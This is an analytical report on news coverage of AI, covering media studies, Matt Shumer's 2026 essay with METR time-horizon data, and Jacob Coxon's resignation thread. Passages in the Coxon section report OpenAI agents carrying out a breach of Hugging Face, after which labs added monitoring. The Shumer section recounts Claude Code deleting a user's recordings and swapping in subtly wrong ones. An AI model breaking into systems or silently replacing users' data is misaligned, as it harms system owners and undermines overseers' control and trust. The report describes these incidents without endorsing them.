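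The studies conflict partly because they cover different periods. Most of the research behind Nielsen's argument predates the AI boom that began with ChatGPT in November 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues compared articles from before and after ChatGPT's launch using FrameNet, a database that groups words by the kind of situation they describe. Words of warning became much more common, as did references to "AI risks" that left unclear who or what was in danger.

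But coverage was already sceptical before ChatGPT. In the 208 articles from 2021–22, disappointment was more common than hype, and the most common complaint, made in 53% of them, was that AI had technical shortcomings. Only five mentioned mass job losses. A scale from positive to negative puts "AI is overrated" and "AI is dangerous" at the same end, even though someone who fears AI would be reassured to hear that it is overrated. Some findings of negative coverage are therefore not evidence of alarm.

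The choice of newspaper matters at least as much as the date. The three US dailies covered the same events in the same year, and the same students coded them:

| Newspaper | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| *The New York Times* | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| *The Washington Post* | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| All articles | 208 | 46% | 37% |

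The positive lead in the last row comes almost entirely from the *Journal*, which published nearly half of the articles. If each newspaper counted equally, the result would be about 42% mostly benefits and 40% mostly costs. Readers or researchers who looked only at the *Post* would get a very different impression of AI from those who looked only at the *Journal*.

Many large samples also leave out such newspapers. For the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues started with 163,314 links to suitable articles but could retrieve the text of only 26%, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages. Their results therefore lean towards free news, whereas most close studies of US coverage focus on a few expensive newspapers.

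Country matters too, though less than it first appears. Piper and Pearman estimate that 33% of AI articles in North American newspapers were negative, compared with 13–15% in the other three regions. In their sample of 4,000 articles that mentioned AI only in passing or by accident, 41% were negative in North America and 15–25% elsewhere. North American newspapers are more negative in general, and seem somewhat less negative about AI than about other subjects.

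Piper and Pearman also found that the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5 when they compared articles of similar tone. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompts in their appendix define tone by how a story portrays AI. Adjusting for tone therefore removes some of the concern about AI that they set out to measure. Their list of cautionary words also includes "trust", "security" and "responsibility", which would also fit a positive story about safer hospital software.

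*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) is the clearest test of how the coding method affects results. The researchers analysed 2,594 articles from Swiss, German, British and US newspapers, dated November 2020 to November 2022, in two ways. Eleven trained coders read the articles and found 1,588 that offered an interpretation of AI. A program also grouped the words into topics and rated the sentiment of each topic. Both methods found that articles most often discussed AI in terms of everyday progress and its dangers. But the articles mostly presented AI as a benefit according to the human coders, and as a threat according to the program.

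Zai and colleagues think the program was wrong because it missed the context and could not tell what position a speaker took. For instance, an article about software that finds tumours early contains many grim words even though the news is good. The program also identified 33% of the voices as politicians, compared with 3% for the human coders, because it counted people whom an article merely described. These errors are a reason to distrust the overall level of negativity in studies based on word sentiment. They are less of a problem for comparisons over time, since a program that makes the same mistakes before and after ChatGPT can still detect a change.

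Language models handle context better, but they also disagree with one another. Piper and Pearman had both GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash code every article, and GPT-4o's odds of producing a cautionary keyword were about half of Gemini's. That gap is nearly as large as the one between North American and Chinese newspapers. The regional comparison still holds because both models coded every region, but an estimate of how cautious the press is overall depends a good deal on which model does the coding.

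Hype and alarm can also appear in the same article. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. The newspapers often compared AI to nuclear weapons and treated its arrival as unavoidable even though its course was uncertain. Magalhães thinks this served large technology companies because readers heard little from people who wanted to resist the technology. In *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, Ranieri examined 104 articles from two Brazilian newspapers, including *Folha de S. Paulo*, which Magalhães and Smit also studied, and called the coverage superficial and uncritical. Both descriptions can be true if a newspaper can sound worried about AI while hardly questioning what companies say about it.

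Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, offer a way to think about this overlap. They used software to find recurring topics in millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024, and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They describe three continuing debates: whether AI's abilities come from human design or emerge as systems grow, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow development down or speed it up. An enthusiast and an alarmist may disagree only about how fast to develop AI, while both believe that it is powerful and increasingly like a mind, a view questioned in the disappointed articles of 2021–22. Anthis and colleagues designed their study to develop theory, not to test it, so it doesn't show which side of each debate has had more coverage.

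These studies suggest that the press as a whole has leaned toward neither hype nor alarm. Reporters have relied on industry sources throughout. Before ChatGPT, the tone of coverage was mildly positive on average but varied widely between newspapers. Warnings have become more common since.

### How often extinction comes up

The 27-country study has the best figures on news reports of harm from AI. Between January 2022 and October 2024, 16,312 of its articles reported at least one harm, and an article could report several kinds.

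| Type of risk | Share of articles that report a harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,180 of the 42,853 AI articles the team collected, or under 3%, fell into the existential category. This probably overstates how often extinction itself came up, because the category also includes loss of control over AI and AI-driven war, but GPT-4o may have missed up to 30% of relevant cases.

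Existential risk was most prominent in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and least prominent in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). In the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues found a related difference in the United States. In coverage of the safety and failures of AI systems, right-leaning outlets focused on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about weak guardrails and unreliable answers.

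Studies of US newspapers suggest that extinction became a standard topic after ChatGPT's release. Only a few of 208 articles from 2021–22 mentioned a threat to humanity, and the word "superintelligence" hardly appeared except in criticism. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a study of established US media, lists existential risk as one of five main fears, along with disinformation, job losses, biased algorithms and environmental harm, but the list doesn't show how common each fear was.

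Researchers know much less about whom reporters quote on extinction. Zai and colleagues found that campaigners, citizens and experts from outside science leaned towards apocalyptic claims about AI, while politicians and business people were the most euphoric. The articles they studied date from before May 2023, when the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction. A reporter can now write an alarming article quoting only industry sources, so older findings that industry voices make coverage optimistic may no longer apply. None of these studies covers whom reporters have quoted on extinction since the statement.

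The largest samples also end in September and October 2024, even in papers published in 2026, so they include no coverage from the two years before Coxon's resignation.

### What counts of articles cannot show about readers

A content analysis counts each article once, however many people read it, and doesn't measure how readers interpreted it. Vicsek and colleagues note that people rarely adopt a newspaper's framing wholesale, and that its influence varies with education, values and experience of the subject. Automated analysis can also group together wording that serves opposite purposes. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* finds that journalists use humanlike language for AI both when they repeat companies' stories and when they attack them, for instance by calling chatbots "bullshitters".

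The samples also miss much of what people see. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Americans named social media most often as a source of information on AI, but few of these studies cover social media. Piper and Pearman used only English-language newspapers, so their Chinese articles come from *China Daily* and the *South China Morning Post*, which most people in China don't read.

Even a close match between coverage and opinion wouldn't show which came first. Warnings became more common in the news during the years when worry rose most in Pew's surveys, but millions of people also first tried a chatbot in those years and may have become worried without the news's influence. Readers can also influence reporters. Several of the journalists who spoke to the Reuters Institute had to meet traffic targets, which led them back to topics that had already drawn readers.

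## The essay "Something Big Is Happening", February 2026

In February 2026 Matt Shumer posted a 5,000-word essay about AI on X titled "Something Big Is Happening". By X's count, it had more than 80 million views within three days. Shumer, 26, heads OthersideAI, which makes an AI writing assistant called HyperWrite. The essay is a first-person account, and most of its warnings are about jobs. Several outlets gave the title incorrectly as "Something Big Is Coming".

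### How Shumer wrote it and how it spread

Shumer was with his parents for Super Bowl weekend and tried to explain to them why a new OpenAI programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had unsettled him. He complained in an interview in QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) that other pieces on the subject were "written for nerds by nerds". He was thinking particularly of his father, a lawyer a few years from retirement.

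Shumer wrote the essay with Claude's help. He gave the model articles he had read over the years, told it where he agreed and disagreed, and had it interview him. He spent more than an hour answering the first round of questions. According to TBPN's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026), he then wrote a first draft himself and went back to Claude for criticism and help with wording. Three friends also reviewed drafts.

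He posted it on Tuesday 10 February, and nearly all the views came within three days. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reported 33 million views early on, and SeanZoR (2026), in *Something Big Is Happening*, a summary on GitHub, recorded 39.7 million for the same day. By Wednesday evening the count was over 60 million, according to Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him*. On Thursday morning it was 73 million. On Friday the Japanese technology site @IT, in *「今は嵐の前の静けさ」AI開発者が放つ警告*, reported more than 80 million. Olson (2026), in *The AI panic ignores something important*, still gave the figure as "more than 80 million" the following week.

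The figures were for views, but some reporters treated them as numbers of readers. Fanpage.it's *Cosa dice il saggio virale sull'IA* told Italians that 80 million people had read the essay. When the view count was 39.7 million, X also showed 12,807 reposts, 60,571 likes and 106,860 bookmarks, or about one bookmark for every 370 views. A bookmark is probably the best sign in those figures that someone meant to read all 5,000 words, though people also bookmark things they never open again.

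On 11 February, *Fortune* republished a shortened version of the essay as *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026). It left out the passages on METR's measurements and on a model that helped to create itself, which were the parts an outsider could most easily check. The tone also changed. On X, Shumer had written "I think 'less' is more likely" about the forecast that other professions have one to five years, a line quoted in Fortune's *The flawed assumptions behind Matt Shumer's viral X post*. In the republished version, he sees "more disruption, and soon". Readers of the magazine and of X were therefore arguing about somewhat different texts.

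### The devices

The essay opens in February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper looked odd. Shumer thinks AI is now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid. The comparison is vivid but proves little, because people remember early warnings that came true far better than those that didn't. It also puts sceptical readers in an awkward position, because Shumer has told them that people who are about to be surprised will find the warning overblown.

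He bases his authority on his own experience. One heading reads "I know this is real because it happened to me first", and he says people in technology are "not making predictions" but describing what has already happened in their own jobs. He addresses the essay to people he loves. The Indian Express' *'This is much bigger than Covid'* quotes his line about "my family, my friends", who keep asking him about AI and get the polite "cocktail-party version".

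Shumer also anticipates objections. He writes that people who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and found it unimpressive were right at the time, but that the free version is over a year behind the paid one. He says anyone who still thinks progress is stalling has not used current models, has a motive to play it down, or is relying on old experience. His list omits people who use the best models daily and still disagree, and several of his critics were such people.

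Unlike most alarming accounts, the essay gives readers a lot of practical advice: pay $20 a month for Claude or ChatGPT, choose the strongest model, use it for an hour a day on real work, build up savings, be wary of new debt, and rethink what to tell their children about careers. It ends with a request to share it with someone who should be thinking about the subject.

### METR's time horizon

Shumer's best evidence was METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. According to SeanZoR's summary, Shumer told readers that AI could handle ten-minute tasks a year earlier, then hour-long ones, and that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached nearly five hours in November 2025. He said the length was doubling every seven months, possibly every four. Extending this trend, he expected AI to work independently for days within a year, for weeks within two, and on month-long projects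 within three.

His starting point of ten minutes was wrong. METR added OpenAI's o3 to its chart in April 2025, ten months before the essay. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put that model at around 110 minutes. Ten minutes is closer to the figure for 2024 models. Going from ten minutes to five hours in nine months would mean doubling roughly every two months, which is faster than either rate he gave.

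The forecast has held up much better. Starting from five hours in November 2025, a doubling every seven months gives about 16 hours a year later, and a doubling every four months gives about 40. In November 2026 the best models were at about a working week, almost exactly what the faster of Shumer's two rates predicted. Someone who believed the extrapolation in February would have predicted this better than someone who dismissed it as hype. For that update METR added tasks far longer than those in its original set, as Newsroom America notes.

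The phrase "working independently for days" invites the usual misreading of the chart, since the horizon counts a person's hours and not the machine's. The 50% standard also hides how much less AI can do dependably. Wikipedia lists METR's values at two success rates, as they stood on 21 February 2026:

| Model (year of release) | Horizon at 80% success | Horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 2 seconds | 9 seconds |
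| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 10 seconds | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 37 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 29 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 hours 30 minutes |

(In March, METR corrected a calculation error, and its estimate for Opus 4.6 is now 12 hours.) Both columns rise steeply, and METR is right that the trends look alike, but the gap between them has widened. GPT-4's 50% horizon was about six times its 80% horizon, while Opus 4.6's was about fourteen times. On these figures, the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time has grown more slowly than the length of tasks they complete half the time, which is roughly what Shumer's critics complained of.

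*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, October 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI the longer they take people. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. A single doubling time for the whole period therefore overstates progress in 2024 and understates it in 2025.

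The tasks are mostly about software, so these results don't cover lawyers or accountants. In follow-up work METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Shumer's step from code to "law, finance, medicine" assumes that other fields will follow the same trend and also catch up to the level of software, and there is some support only for the first assumption. AllMind's *Matt Shumer's viral blog about AI's looming impact on knowledge workers* summarises a critique in *Fortune* that gives a reason for doubt. Training by trial and error works best where a computer can tell good work from bad, and programmers can test code automatically, while in other professions even the graders disagree. On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, human experts agreed with each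 other about 71% of the time and an automated grader agreed with them about 66% of the time.

### "I am no longer needed"

Shumer wrote that AI had taken over the technical work of his job. He says he describes an app in plain English, walks away for four hours, and returns to a finished product that is "usually perfect". Nobody else can check this because he gave no log of attempts and failures, but it is probably true of some of his work. Even Gary Marcus, the harshest of the well-known critics, accepts in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* that something changed around then and that users can leave the newest systems alone for longer.

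The claim of "usually perfect" work is harder to accept. METR's formula, applied to the two values for Opus 4.6 in the table, gives a success rate of about two-thirds on a task that takes a person four hours. A task that takes an AI agent four hours would normally take a person longer, so the odds would be worse. METR's scoring is also lenient in that a program checks the result. When METR's researchers judged the work as a whole, performance dropped substantially. Marcus cites the journalist Kelsey Piper, who is often optimistic about AI and found Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. It once deleted recordings of English sounds that Piper had obtained from a teacher and replaced them with subtly wrong ones.

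Shumer's work may have been unusually well suited to AI. Building a new app from a description is much easier for AI than changing an old system that thousands of people depend on. Harry Khachatrian, a software engineer and film critic, objected that AI "isn't replacing senior engineers". The models of late 2026 are considerably stronger, but none of the six that Epoch AI tried met its standard for an employee.

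### A model that helped to create itself

Shumer based this claim on OpenAI's technical documentation, which he quoted accurately. It calls GPT-5.3-Codex the company's "first model that was instrumental in creating itself". The next sentence of the documentation explains that OpenAI's staff used early versions to debug the training, manage the deployment and diagnose test results, so people were still running the project. Shumer went on to write that the people building AI believe an "intelligence explosion" has begun.

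Later evidence supports the weaker version of this claim. When METR examined Anthropic in the autumn, one of its main pieces of evidence was a plot of the company's internal test scores. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the plot's slope roughly doubled around October 2025, four months before the essay. METR's best guess is that progress became twice as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. By that estimate, the company would have progressed only about 1.2 times as fast as before without it. Extra computing power did not explain the change, and hiring or a single breakthrough could have started it but not sustained it for so long.

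Two years of progress in one is also Anthropic's own threshold, beyond which it plans stricter security and monitoring. In August it said it had not reached that threshold. METR's central estimate is right at the threshold, but the uncertainty is large. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

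So at least one company had a feedback loop, and Shumer was early to tell a mass audience about it. A loop that doubles the pace is still far from an explosion. Shumer also quoted Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors autonomously, and that time has not yet passed. In November the models could not design a new test of AI that METR's staff found useful.

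### Half of entry-level office jobs

Shumer told readers that Amodei "has publicly predicted that AI will eliminate 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs" in one to five years. He left out the "could" in Amodei's warning that up to half of these jobs could go. The forecast runs to about 2030, so it is too early to judge whether it was right, but it is possible to ask whether such losses have started.

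National productivity figures don't show AI replacing entry-level office workers on a large scale. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years. If entry-level office jobs were a tenth of all work and firms had already given half of them to AI without losing output, output per hour would be about 5% higher, a change that would be hard for economists to miss. Smaller changes could easily go unnoticed in the average. Shumer was worried about new graduates, but a law firm that keeps its staff and hires three graduates instead of six barely affects a national statistic.

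Workers' share of the economy looks more like what he described. Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, as the International Business Times reported in December, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Replacing workers with software would lower that share, but so would a rise in profits from other causes, and the figure alone doesn't show which is responsible.

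Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard and formerly President Obama's chief economic adviser, tried to separate the effects of AI in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026. He estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These gains come from spending on AI and from richer shareholders, and would be the same even if no office worker had changed how they work. Furman called the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". Shumer had led people to expect more than this, though he did say the effects would take time to spread through the economy.

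### The end of 2026

Shumer's prediction with the nearest deadline was that "the capability for massive disruption could be here by the end of this year", which is now less than four weeks away. In software and other work that a machine can check, AI now completes week-long tasks about half the time, and a reasonable person could call that a capability for massive disruption. The November tests do not support the prediction for work that depends on judgment. The words "could" and "massive" are vague enough that Shumer could claim success in nearly any event.

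He made a bolder prediction that drew less attention. If AI "even kind of works" on a task today, he wrote, "you can be almost certain that in six months it'll do it near perfectly." METR's curve allows a rough check. In February, Opus 4.6 completed 12-hour tasks about half the time. With a horizon of 40 hours in November, and a curve as steep as before, the best models would complete 12-hour tasks about 65% of the time, which is a big improvement in nine months but well short of "near perfectly".

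### The critics and Shumer's reply

Marcus's main objection was that Shumer gave no reliability data. Shumer offered no evidence that AI can write whole complex apps without errors, and he described METR's chart without mentioning that it uses a 50% success standard and focuses on code. He also left out a different METR study, in which programmers sometimes believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. This matters because Shumer's essay relies on his impression of his own work. These criticisms are sound, but Marcus went too far when he objected that no AI can do every five-hour task without error, since no person can either.

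In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing* (2026), Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accept that AI completes complex tasks at record speed but call the essay's tone irresponsible. They argue that opening with a pandemic that killed millions was bound to cause fear, and that fear puts pressure on legislators to restrict a tool anybody with a smartphone can use. They also see a contradiction between Shumer's claim that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future and his advice that anyone can now build an app. The two claims fit together well enough, since a few companies can control what a product becomes while millions use it. The policies they propose instead, such as a legal "right to compute" and school choice, are a political programme, and Chilson and Frazier offer no evidence about jobs.

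Others pointed to Shumer's interests. He sells an AI writing tool and has invested in the chip company Etched and in start-ups that connect AI agents with one another. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* quotes Paulo Carvao in *Forbes*, who thought some of the advice was sound but felt that the essay "reads at times like a sales pitch". Shumer recommends subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT, not to his own product, though he does invite readers to follow him on X for news of which model is best. Kumar, in *Something Big Is Being Sold*, went through the essay claim by claim and found almost no lies, but complained that Shumer had presented true facts without their context.

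The most damaging criticism is that in 2024 Shumer announced Reflection 70B as the world's top open-source model, and others could not reproduce the results. Some accused him of fraud. Busola's *AI's Impact on Society* (2026) reports that he apologised and said, "I got ahead of myself". This history is a good reason to discount the claims readers have to take on trust, above all the one about perfect apps. It has little bearing on METR's trend or OpenAI's documentation, which anyone can examine.

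Within days, Shumer posted that he had not meant to scare people and that the reaction was "much more extreme than I expected", according to Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI*. He argued that people deserved to know even if there was only a small chance that he was right, and elsewhere he put this at "even if there is a 20% chance". That argument works for advice that would do little harm if he were wrong, such as saving money or trying the tools. But the essay sounds much more certain. It contains "I know", "you're next" and a future that is "about to" knock on the door, and a reader would hardly guess that a 20% chance was enough for him. In interviews he was also more careful about professions: AI might do a junior lawyer's drafting soon, but would not argue in court for years, and partners might thrive.

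Megan McArdle of *The Washington Post* argued in Shumer's favour. Some had dismissed the essay as "AI-generated word salad", and she replied that if word salad could persuade so many people, the critics should think AI more disruptive, not less. The reply is clever, but its premise is weak. Shumer wrote the first draft himself, so the essay shows what a person can do with Claude's help. Its view count shows that it spread, but how many people it persuaded is unknown.

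### Citrini's 2028 scenario

Later the same month Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo from June 2028 that it labelled a scenario, not a prediction. In the story, companies replace office staff with AI and spend the savings on more AI, the people they lay off spend less, and other companies respond by cutting staff too. US unemployment passes 10% and share prices fall by more than a third. Unlike Shumer's essay, which offered his own experience as proof, the memo described a mechanism with numbers, so economists could dispute each step.

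Shares in several companies that the memo had named, including DoorDash and American Express, fell on the next trading day, and news reports attributed much of the fall to the memo. Its effect is hard to know, because investors were also reacting to tariff news that day and were already nervous about AI. By the time *Fortune* republished Shumer's essay, software companies had lost about $1 trillion in value in a single week, and he cited the loss as evidence. The Bloomberg Opinion column that Advisor Perspectives (2026) carried describes his post as striking a nerve "in the middle of huge selloffs" of software and finance companies. The selloffs may have done more to draw attention to the memo and the essay than the two texts did to lower share prices.

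## A researcher's resignation post and the concern of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His seven posts were much shorter than Shumer's essay of seven months earlier, which was mostly about jobs, but they drew about twice as many views. Over the next two weeks Anthropic's chief executive, the US president and the president of the European Commission all took public positions on the danger.

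### The weeks before the post

Real break-ins had already put AI in the news that summer. On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the breach by OpenAI's agents. More than 1,200 agents took part, according to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation in a student newspaper hostile to calls for a slowdown. Anthropic announced something similar about its own models around the same time. The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) that both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring.

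Two days after the disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic. On 26 August the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page report on the Hugging Face incident. People who followed AI closely therefore had little to learn from Coxon about the incidents or insiders' worries.

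### From the thread to the president's reply

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. He did this for three years, mostly at OpenAI, and moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. A week before he quit, he arranged to switch to safety research, but this did not relieve what he called a "feeling of impending doom", according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).

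He posted the thread on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, California time, from a park bench in San Francisco. *The Wall Street Journal* had published an interview with him 18 minutes earlier, and he spoke to Anderson Cooper on CNN the same day.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied within hours. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) was already quoting his reply shortly after midnight in California.

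Two safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon, and Benton called the account "broadly accurate". Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70% unless there is stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Pachocki wrote, "This is a time that calls for extreme caution." The companies said much less. Anthropic sent CBS News a statement about its strong safeguards, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets.

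On Wednesday Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". By the end of the week the subject had come up on Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show, and the singer Sheryl Crow had posted about it. Two parents stopped Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, at his daughter's hockey game to ask what was going on.

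Amodei replied on Saturday 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and on Sunday he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, compared the essay with Coxon's post and found that Coxon and Amodei agree about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon also objected to private companies making such decisions, while in Amodei's essay Anthropic sets its own pace and invites outside evaluators to watch.

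paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That seems too harsh. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and few chief executives in that position would side with a former employee who had just accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also backed the call for a slower pace, which made it harder for politicians to treat Coxon as a lone dissenter.

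President Trump's tone on AI has changed more than his policy since September. On Monday 14 September he called the risk of extinction a "hoax" on Truth Social, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that he announced plans for an AI force five days later, and in October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. In early November Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

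### Which of Coxon's statements hold up

The thread mixes reports, opinions and predictions. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives all seven posts in Turkish, and Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* has the English wording of the most quoted ones.

Colleagues most clearly confirmed the statement that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Hubinger and Marks said much the same under their own names. This is good evidence that some people inside the companies sincerely believe it, but it doesn't show how common the belief is among thousands of employees, or that it is correct.

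The dates also differ, with Coxon's running to about 2030 and Hubinger's to 2036. Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement, with no calculation that others could check, and it soon changed as people repeated it. The short description of paddo's post puts it at over 10% "this decade", which assigns the same risk to a period less than half as long. The Free Press Journal adds the condition that governments and companies fail to act, which does not appear in the posts that Stanciuc quotes.

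Coxon also wrote that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Outsiders can't check this, though how quickly senior staff agreed in public fits his account. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz described the week as a preference cascade, in which people voice a belief they had kept quiet once they see others voice it.

His statement that neither company "is acting responsibly" is an opinion, and a later interview weakens it as testimony. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, but feared that pressure to move fast would lead teams to cut corners. Many readers would assume that someone who had just resigned had witnessed irresponsible conduct. His objection was to the race itself, and anyone who knew the public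 facts could have made it. The same is true of his remarks that entering the race is an "arrogant gamble" and that no other human activity is as dangerous.

Some of his predictions can't be tested yet. He expected superhuman systems "soon" that could hack anything, transform any field overnight and gain real power and resources, but he gave no date. The summer's break-ins were a step toward that level of hacking, though still far from it. His remark that progress was not slowing was easier to check, and METR's November estimate of a shorter doubling time supports it.

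Coxon was also optimistic that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between US companies to slow down more feasible. Four days later Amodei made his call and two rivals supported it. This is some evidence that Coxon was right, although the rivals' public support is still well short of an agreement.

Critics also questioned his standing. The phrase "three years" at "both OpenAI and Anthropic" is accurate but could mislead, since he had spent only about four months at Anthropic. Some critics said six weeks, but four months is consistent with his leaving two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, at six months. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned OpenAI shares, but he had criticised OpenAI just as sharply,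 so his warning was hardly an attempt to raise their price.

Forlini (2026), who covers AI for *Fortune*, complained instead that Coxon left the public alarmed and with no idea what to do. Shumer had filled his essay with practical advice. Coxon ended his thread with an appeal to researchers at AI companies, asking whether they would want to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind, a decision that most people who saw the thread did not have to make.

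### How far it spread, compared with earlier warnings

The Associated Press wrote that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight". That figure was a count of views, so the number of people must have been much smaller. X showed over 115 million views on 9 September, over 150 million the next afternoon, 169 million on the morning of 13 September and still around 170 million ten days later. Roughly two-thirds of the views therefore came within about a day.

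Earlier resignations had drawn far less attention. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the number of views for both, and the number of reposts for Sharma. SeanZoR's early count for Shumer's essay offers another comparison.

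| Post | Views when counted | Reposts | Reposts per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Not given | Not given |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million | About 5,000 | 5.0 |
| Shumer, February 2026 | 39.7 million | 12,807 | 0.3 |
| Coxon, September 2026 | 169 million | 164,000 | 1.0 |

People reposted Sharma's post about once for every 200 views and Coxon's thread about once for every 1,000. The gap arises partly because a small post circulates mostly among followers who already care about the subject. Large accounts, news coverage or X's ranking of posts probably also brought Coxon's thread many of its views, so readers' eagerness to share it explains less of its reach than the total suggests.

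### Why this one

Seniority can't be the reason, because Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever were both far better known than Coxon. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger and put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, resigned in 2024 after disputes over safety.

Coxon's wording may have helped the post spread. It named two companies, a danger and a date, in sentences short enough to put on a television screen. Sharma's letter quoted the poets Rilke and William Stafford, and NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* called it cryptic. Leike's post was about priorities inside a company. But plain wording alone had not been enough before. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had been equally blunt for years, and told *The Wall Street Journal*, as cited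 by Hindustan Times, that the message "never broke containment until now".

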